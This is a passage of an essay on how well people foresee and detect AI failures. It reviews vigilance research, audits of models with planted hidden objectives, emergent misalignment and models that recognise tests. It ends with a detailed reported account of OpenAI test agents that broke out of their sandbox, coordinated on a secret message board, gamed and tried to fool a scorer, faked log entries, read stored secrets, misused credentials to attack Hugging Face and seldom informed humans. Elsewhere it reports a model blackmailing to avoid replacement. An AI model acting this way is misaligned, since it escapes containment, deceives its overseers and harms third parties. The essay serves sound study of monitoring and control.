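Kurzweil's most famous prediction has done better. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has not yet won his own bet on the question, because it requires hours of conversation. He looks unreliable if every prediction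 counts equally, but someone in 1999 who cared only about conversation would have learned more from him than from most of his critics.

Brooks had expected people to become more like robots as robots improved. By 2026 a company he founded had put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but most people had not noticeably changed in this way. He had also bet that real intelligence would need "the juice", an undiscovered principle of biology. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he points out that today's models still consist of artificial neurons much like those of 1960, with later inventions around them and an enormous amount of computation. That seems to count against his bet, unless he is right that these models are not really intelligent.

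On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more in the middle of 2026 and left 19 open. He had predicted that no company would deploy a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house until 2028 at the earliest. He now expects it to take much longer, because nobody has given even a plausible demonstration. He says his main fault was optimism, though people thought him pessimistic in 2018.

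Brooks often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which helps him because such a forecast can fail only if the event happens early. He also decides what counts as the event happening. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked, even in one part of a large American city, before 2032. The company Waymo appears to offer this already, but Brooks does not regard its cars as driverless in the sense the industry promised, because remote staff help them when they get stuck. Another judge might call that forecast wrong. But Brooks did count Waymo's cars as driverless when he scored a different forecast, even though this made him less likely to be right.

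Brooks has missed rapid growth too. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, and he says he did not foresee anything like it.

### Who foresaw models trained on text

Brooks answers "No and yes" when he asks himself whether he saw large language models coming. These are the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and they learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key paper. He was right about the timing and about the paper, which introduced the transformer and was then six months old. But he had no idea what the next big thing would be. At the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he did not yet recognise that it had begun, and still thought it might be a combination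 of neural networks and explicit rules.

A few people came closer to the idea behind today's language models. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AI. A program that is good at predicting the next letter can store a text in less space, and to predict very well it would need to know a great deal about language and the world. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter offered a prize of €50,000 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, for much the same reason. Both men had correctly identified text prediction as important to AI, though neither foretold that companies would scale it up until the resulting programs could write software.

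In 1988, Moravec had already explained part of the order in which AI abilities arrived. He observed that it is fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and board games, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. AI systems accordingly reached gold-medal standard in mathematics before any robot could reliably deliver a parcel.

People had predicted parts of these models in print, but their predictions were scattered among many ideas that led nowhere, and nobody could have known which to believe. Such predictions are little help to someone who has to prepare. A committee appointed in 2002 to watch for the dangers in Joy's essay would have inspected robots, gene laboratories and experiments with molecular machines, and would have had little reason to look at attempts to compress Wikipedia.

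### A feared disaster that did not happen

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and sceptics sometimes cite the episode as an example of misplaced alarm. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg combined genes from a virus possibly linked to cancer with genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers soon showed how to mix the genes of almost any organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) describes the reaction. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that the results would be irreversible and that future generations would curse his colleagues. Another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, wanted the Nobel committee to announce that it would never award a prize for such work.

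Berg himself called for a worldwide pause. In 1975 more than 100 scientists from over a dozen countries met at Asilomar in California to debate the danger. They agreed to continue the research, with strict limits on the riskier experiments. Laboratories would need airlocks and special ventilation, and researchers had to weaken their microbes so that they would die outside. Biologists have since done many such experiments without causing the epidemic that Berg and his critics feared.

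Nautilus concludes that history proved the alarmed scientists wrong, and in the next sentence credits careful biologists with preventing the disaster. Either explanation could be true. As Brown and Duguid said of prophets of doom, people may heed a warning and so prevent what it predicted.

Some invented numbers show how little a harmless outcome proves. Suppose that in 1975 there was a 30% chance that the danger was real, and that with precautions even a real danger had a 90% chance of causing no disaster. After years without a disaster, the chance that the danger was real is

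(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28, or about 28%.

Years of safety have hardly changed it. Now suppose that biologists had taken no precautions, and that a real danger would then have had only a 20% chance of causing no disaster. The same quiet years would have brought the figure down to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

We can therefore learn much more about the danger from a good record when people have been careless. Likewise, if an AI company keeps a model under tight restrictions and the model does no harm, outsiders learn little about what it would do without those restrictions.

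Other evidence can separate the two explanations. In 1979 American government researchers gave mice bacteria that carried DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. From the late 1970s the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules, and biologists carried out many experiments that the original rules had restricted, but no epidemic followed. So the fears of 1975 were probably exaggerated for ordinary gene splicing. People learned this by testing the danger directly and by loosening the rules gradually, which they could do because they had started carefully.

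Laboratories have also been careless with germs that everyone knows are dangerous. In 2014 American officials found old vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box at one laboratory, and another laboratory mixed a deadly strain of influenza into a shipment of a harmless one. The laboratories could have prevented these mistakes without foreseeing anything surprising. Nautilus reasonably concludes that even diligent precautions can fail.

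### What surprise means for the people who build AI

Sceptics usually direct the argument from surprise at people who warn about AI. It is a good argument against a detailed scenario, because the forecasters most confident about the details have often been wrong. But reassurances also rely on forecasts. A company that tests a new model for its ability to hack, deceive and help make biological weapons is predicting that these are the abilities that matter. Brooks's assurance that AI would not "jump up and surprise us" was also a forecast. If the developments that matter most are usually unforeseen, makers will often be looking for the wrong thing.

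Waymo had a small surprise of this kind in December 2025. As Brooks recounts, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at many junctions. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat such junctions as if they had stop signs. As an extra precaution, a car sometimes sent a request for a person at the company to check its reading of the situation. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the streets. The engineers hadn't foreseen how a large power cut would affect the whole fleet, and their precaution made the traffic worse.

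Most unexpected developments in technology have been useful, harmless or possible to correct afterwards, so a surprise need not be a disaster. People often fail to foresee the future, but we can't estimate how dangerous AI is from those failures. They mainly mean that confident warnings and confident promises of safety both need more support than they usually get.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that a danger nobody can describe gives no guidance about what to do. A company could not use it to decide whether to delay a model for a week or for ten years, and people could have raised the same vague worry about every new technology. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a version of this argument in Nautilus in 2015, comparing AI at that time to the stage of aviation when a few inventors were tinkering with "flapping-wing contraptions". Rules for jet airliners would have been useless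 to those inventors, and any rules they had written for themselves would soon have been obsolete.

Soares thought it was important to start anyway, and that even vague guidelines would be better than none. Loosemore's comparison partly supports him. An inventor with a flapping machine had good reason to try it from a low hill without passengers, no matter which part he thought might break. Pilots still make the first flights of new airliners without passengers.

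Precautions like these do not require anyone to predict what will go wrong. The scientists at Asilomar did not know which disease might escape, if any, but a microbe that dies outside the laboratory is safer whatever genes it carries. Waymo had not foreseen its traffic jam, but it could still tell its cars to pull over and park. An AI company can keep complete records of what a model does, give it access only to what it needs for its task, release it to a few users first, and keep a way of stopping it that does not depend on the model's cooperation. These measures would help whether the model is stolen, makes serious mistakes or pursues aims of its own.

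General precautions still rest on assumptions. An airlock keeps a germ in but doesn't stop somebody from publishing a dangerous recipe. A test environment confines a model only if its builders have thought of every way out, and a record of a model's actions is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. General precautions also take money and time, and a company that guarded equally against everything imaginable would never release a product. At Asilomar, the scientists dealt with this by matching the strictness of the rules to the apparent risk of each experiment. They had to judge which experiments were more dangerous, which is much easier than predicting an epidemic.

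## Experiments on whether people notice

Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested how well people notice problems when their job is to watch for them. More recently, AI researchers have planted faults in models to test whether their colleagues can find them.

### People who watch for rare events

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and volunteers on a two-hour watch had to report each double jump. According to PsyToolkit, a collection of software for psychology experiments, the pointer made a double jump on just over half a percent of the steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that volunteers missed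 about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well but want to be surer before they report it. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may have stopped paying attention. An AI company would need to know which explanation applied, because better displays might help staff who can't see a problem but would do little for staff who see it and hesitate to report it for fear of a false alarm.

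Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, while log entries remain available to read. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied a task closer to reading logs. People searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, and could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. When only 1% of the pictures contained a tool, people missed a far larger share of the tools than when half did, and they decided much more quickly that a picture had none. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in searches for road hazards, items in luggage and signs of disease in medical images.

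Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases by themselves in one laboratory session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer. They missed far fewer cancers, and all six found the same seven of the 15 that had been missed in normal work. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so the two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. But people would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the misses.

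The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger effect in a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 30% (in 1% of pictures) | 7% (in 50%) |
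| Cancers in mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 30% (in about 1% of cases) | 12% (in 50%) |
| Illegal items in a luggage game (Association for Psychological Science) | 73% (below 0.15%) | 8% (above 1%) |

This effect is hard to train away. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when they inserted bursts of common targets and told people how they had done, which also produced more false alarms.

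### Trust in a machine that usually works

Another difficulty for people who supervise AI is that the system usually works well. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues studied this in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered, managed the fuel and supervised an automatic system meant to handle engine faults. They caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine caught nearly all of them.

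Parasuraman later reviewed the research with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that this kind of complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. They also reviewed automation bias, which leads people to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

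Relying on a good machine is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything. But an engineer who has approved a thousand harmless actions by an agent will tend to look less closely at the next one.

### Why large logs are the hard case

Nobody can read everything that a company's agents do, so an automatic monitor has to select what people see. Even with a very good monitor, they still have to search for rare targets. As a made-up example, suppose agents carry out a million tasks a week and ten go badly wrong. The monitor flags 99% of the bad tasks and 1% of the good ones. Staff then receive about 10,010 records, and only about ten of them show bad tasks. That is 0.1%, the same rate as the rarest items in the luggage game.

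If staff found the bad records as often as the players found those items, each bad task would have a chance of about

0.99 × 0.27 ≈ 0.27

of being discovered. With ten independent chances a week, the probability that staff would find at least one is

1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96, or about 96%.

Rarity would then cause little delay. But if the fault occurred only once a week, staff would take nearly four weeks on average to find it (1 ÷ 0.27). A single event that did lasting harm would probably go unnoticed.

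Reading a log differs from looking at luggage, and staff may do better when they can discuss a record or run more checks. But their job is harder than a radiologist's in one respect, because radiologists know what a cancer looks like. A record of misbehaviour may look like ordinary work. If it does, the ten chances are not independent, because someone who misreads one example will probably misread the others.

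Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to measure how many their staff miss. AI companies could do the same with faked records of misbehaviour. They would learn their miss rate only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to fake, but that is much better than assuming the rate is zero.

### A search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue a flawed aim, then asked teams that did not know the aim to investigate the model.

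The aim was to please reward models, the programs that developers use to score a model's answers during training. The experimenters gave their model invented documents in which reward models had about fifty strange preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy many of these preferences, even when this made an answer worse, and to avoid admitting what it was doing. The model also began to satisfy preferences that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of a list of separate habits.

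Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three of them received the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective in time. They questioned the model, searched the training data and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into patterns that people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find the objective.

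This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, but less so for customers and outside testers, who often have the same limited access as the fourth team. There were only four teams, though, so the fourth might have failed for other reasons. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences the model was exploiting, and there would probably be no such documents for an aim that arose by accident.

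Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent. In July 2025 it reported that the agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the company combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A company can run such agents far more often than it can assemble teams of researchers, so even a low success rate could be useful. However, the experimenters know which answer is right because they planted the objective. Someone auditing a real model has to decide which of many conflicting reports to believe, and some of them are false alarms.

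*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended the exercise to 56 models with planted behaviours. Some tools that worked well when tested alone helped an AI investigator much less than expected. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, as Marks's model partly had, were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. One successful audit is therefore weak evidence of how well the same investigators would do with another kind of model.

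### A danger found by accident

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted. They were studying whether models can describe habits acquired in training, and one model that had learned to write insecure code gave strange answers when asked about its values.

Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, arguing, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's figure was about 6%. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, because training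 on one narrow task had led to bad behaviour in many unrelated situations.

The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. It disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer, so testers who did not know about the trigger would probably have judged the model safe.

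Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various results, and they rated this one as highly surprising. The people best placed to design a test for the problem would therefore have had little reason to do so. But the problem was easy to find once somebody asked the right question, because the model expressed its views openly. Brooks could fairly say that makers had found a fault in the laboratory and studied it there, though not that they had chosen it.

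In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI partly explained the effect. They found a pattern of internal activity in the affected models that resembled a villainous character, which a model might learn from its training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and training the model on a few hundred good examples reversed much of the damage. If the researchers are right, training on bad code shifts a model toward the sort of character who would write it, and the model then plays that character in other tasks.

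That explanation does not tell a developer which questions will bring the character out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training predicted some of the variation. They also found that the training changed the model's response to the training examples and to the unrelated questions in similar ways, which may help explain how training on code affects answers to questions about values. Developers might eventually use such measurements to decide what to test, but someone would first have to suspect that a given piece of training could have side effects.

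### Models that recognise a test

The researchers in all these experiments assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption has become weaker because models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

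Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and measure how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, reported that the share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They had also trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but they could not say how much of the drop came from a real change and how much from the model recognising tests more often. The model took fewer covert actions when they altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware.

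Such counts can be too low, because a model may detect a test without writing that it has, or too high, because it may mention the possibility of a test without having detected one. Researchers have therefore begun to look for signs of detection in a model's internal activity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, also released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits contained stated suspicions of a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to those suspicions, misbehaviour increased somewhat.

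By February 2026 the problem was affecting what outside testers were willing to conclude. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, that Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

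A simple model shows why recognition weakens a good result. Suppose an AI recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If m is its rate of misbehaviour when it believes a situation is real, then testers will observe

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

so that m = observed rate ÷ (1 − r). If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of tests, the rate in real use would be 1.25% if the AI recognised 20% of the tests, but 5% if it recognised 80%. If they see none at all, m could be zero, or the AI could be recognising every test. The result looks the same, and no correction can separate the two.

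A model that recognizes a test may simply have learned that certain kinds of question need careful answers, as drivers slow down near a police car without planning a crime. Evaluation awareness is therefore not evidence that a model has the lasting hidden aims behind a treacherous turn.

Awareness of being tested can also make models look worse than they are, if they treat an artificial situation as a story and act out the dramatic part. But awareness seemed to have the opposite effect in a 2025 experiment, in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the cases in which it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The model's beliefs were not assigned at random, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who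 saw only the second group would have thought the model much less prone to blackmail.

### From staged tests to real use

In the best-known early experiment on controlling AI, in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence in two text conversations, each with a volunteer who played its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and could win simply by refusing to release it. Both volunteers had been sure they would refuse, and both let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes and won only one. The players agreed to keep the transcripts private, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether they would have given in with something real at stake. The first two games are a reason not to rely on one person's resolve, but they are very little evidence of how often real guards would fail.

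Testers in 2026 can examine real systems, and companies have begun letting outsiders see some of the models they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

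A staged test is at its most informative when something goes wrong. One clear case of a model deceiving its testers shows that it can do so, however artificial the setting. A run of good results is harder to use, even if the model never suspects a test. If 1,000 independent trials produce no misbehaviour, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about

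3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%.

A company whose agents perform a million tasks a week could then still have up to 3,000 bad ones. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the trials. Real users ask for things that no tester thought of, and real tasks may last for days and involve many agents at once.

The people in a staged test are also in an unusual position. Marks's teams had three days to examine a single model and were told to look for something wrong, so they were more like the radiologists in the laboratory session than the same radiologists at work. Their success shows what skilled people can find when they are looking. The staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, whose case METR investigated that August, had other work to do, and nobody had told them there was anything to find.

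## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: what was seen and when it was understood

OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem several times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, an internal team noticed that agents were using the internet when they should have had no access. In June, on-call staff investigated an alert, and in early July, responders cleaned up after agents had taken over a server. OpenAI did not stop the agents until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

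Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure what its models could do at their best, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping hackers, and relied on a closed test environment to contain the agents. A few of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Most used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to keep going on long tasks and to cooperate with other agents.

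### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August 2026. The table follows that account and counts back from 19 July, when an alert finally led staff to stop the tests.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI made of it | Days before 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to get round a block on internet access and fails | No sign that anyone noticed | 72 |
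| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet against the rules | Not recorded | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 22 |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal server, and responders discover a serious compromise | They take the server offline and rebuild it | 14 |
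| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Staff have blocked the routes they know about | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody knows | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data are affected | 3 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests the same day | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare what they have found | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible | |
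| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | | |

The detection delay is 72 days counted from the first attempt to get around a block, 54 from when staff first saw something, and 22 from the June alert. OpenAI has found a file that agents left on the server on 20 April, 90 days before the final alert, but it has not explained what the file was for.

If the harm to prevent was the break-in of 11 July, there were 46 days of warning, counting from what the team saw on 26 May. OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents with Hugging Face, so it would have been too late even if it could have stopped them instantly.

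OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing than to act on it. Most of the 72 days passed before anybody tried to stop them. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. The company did not find and shut down one last version of the experimental model until 29 July.

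### Why the signs looked harmless

The agent of 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files that it could not reach. OpenAI had set this impossible task by mistake. While looking for a workaround, the agent happened to leave a file on a server that many agents shared. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and began writing their own, using the server as a message board.

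OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed this as it happened. The evidence was in records that nobody was reading. The company had automated systems that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had set them up mainly to monitor its staff's use of AI for coding, and much less to monitor training and tests.

People did see something on 26 May, but OpenAI does not say what the internal team thought of it or whether it told anyone. On the same day, agents used other people's credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the attack in July, but its agents were already misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the main break-in.

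The missed sign may also have affected what later models learned. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew up a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison dates the start of the experimental model's training to 11 June, sixteen days after the team's observation, and notes that the model could read earlier agents' messages. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind this model and found that agents had shared information through unauthorised channels in increasingly serious ways, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their limits. If somebody had closed the message board in May, the model would have had less practice.

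The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Responders worked out that agents taking ExploitGym were using the server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have seen this as expected behavior in a hacking test.

Some invented numbers show how much this can weaken an alarm. Suppose that agents get out of control in 1% of hacking tests, and that when they do, the alarm goes off 90% of the time. If it also goes off in 60% of the tests where nothing is wrong, the chance that an alarm means real trouble is

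(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

On a network where harmless activity sets off the alarm only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives about 48%. A responder who has seen many hacking tests could therefore reasonably dismiss signs of hacking. But the responders also had a better warning sign in the message board. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, so a normal test should have contained no messages between them.

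The outage of 4 July was harder to dismiss. Responders found that somebody had gained full control of the server, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker. These were sensible ways to deal with a security hole, but they did nothing about the agents' habit of looking for holes. On-call staff had known about the message board for more than a week, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about it or see why it mattered.

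Tests resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. This somewhat resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, though six weeks is a short time for that to develop. A simpler explanation is that several groups each had part of the evidence and nobody combined it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day (on the 16th, according to Willison's chronology), but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached its data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had removed its own agents from a server they had taken over.

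OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, which concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the attacker without help.

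### When OpenAI knew

Journalists have described OpenAI's ignorance in different ways. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, and blames inadequate monitoring. The Indian Express describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses more on what staff had seen, and concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

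All three can be right, because each is about knowing a different thing. Some employees knew on 26 May that agents were getting onto the internet. On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, and responders knew on 5 July that somebody had taken over a server. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had ended it. Poor monitoring explains only part of the delay, since the tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people then had to decide what the alerts meant.

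OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It does not say which signals it means or what the response should have been. It is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

Almost everything known about who saw what comes from OpenAI. Much of its account is embarrassing to the company and therefore easier to believe, but the account has a serious gap after 26 May. Outsiders may eventually learn more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

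### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

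Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the board. Agents divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents deliberately spoiled their own chances on the test to gather information that would help the others.

Impossible tasks drove much of this, as they had in May. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

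(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up the scorer to check that record. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

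Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI identified an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, though the researchers did not have time to check this sorting carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and no one has found evidence of any larger aim.

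Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few showed scruples. One declined to take part. Another asked on the message board for permission to email a researcher from a hacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. More often, agents carried on despite such doubts. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

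Agents hardly ever considered telling a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, others that they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead. Joy had hoped that engineers would blow the whistle. The agents were much better placed than any engineer to see what was happening, but OpenAI could not count on them to report it. A clear channel for reporting might change that, and testing one would take little effort.

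The agents put a good deal of effort into concealment. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% faked some entries, mostly in small trials. They were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an attempt to deceive people. The agents usually wrote down their plans, including their plans to cheat, in reasoning that OpenAI could read, so a treacherous turn can't explain why OpenAI took 54 days to act.

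### Six days on site

The investigation had severe limits, which Wijk and colleagues describe at length. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though the company had at first planned on only two days. Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during that time, and that they did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably different report.

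OpenAI restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material came from the last week. They could not examine the events of May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

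They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". The researchers did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

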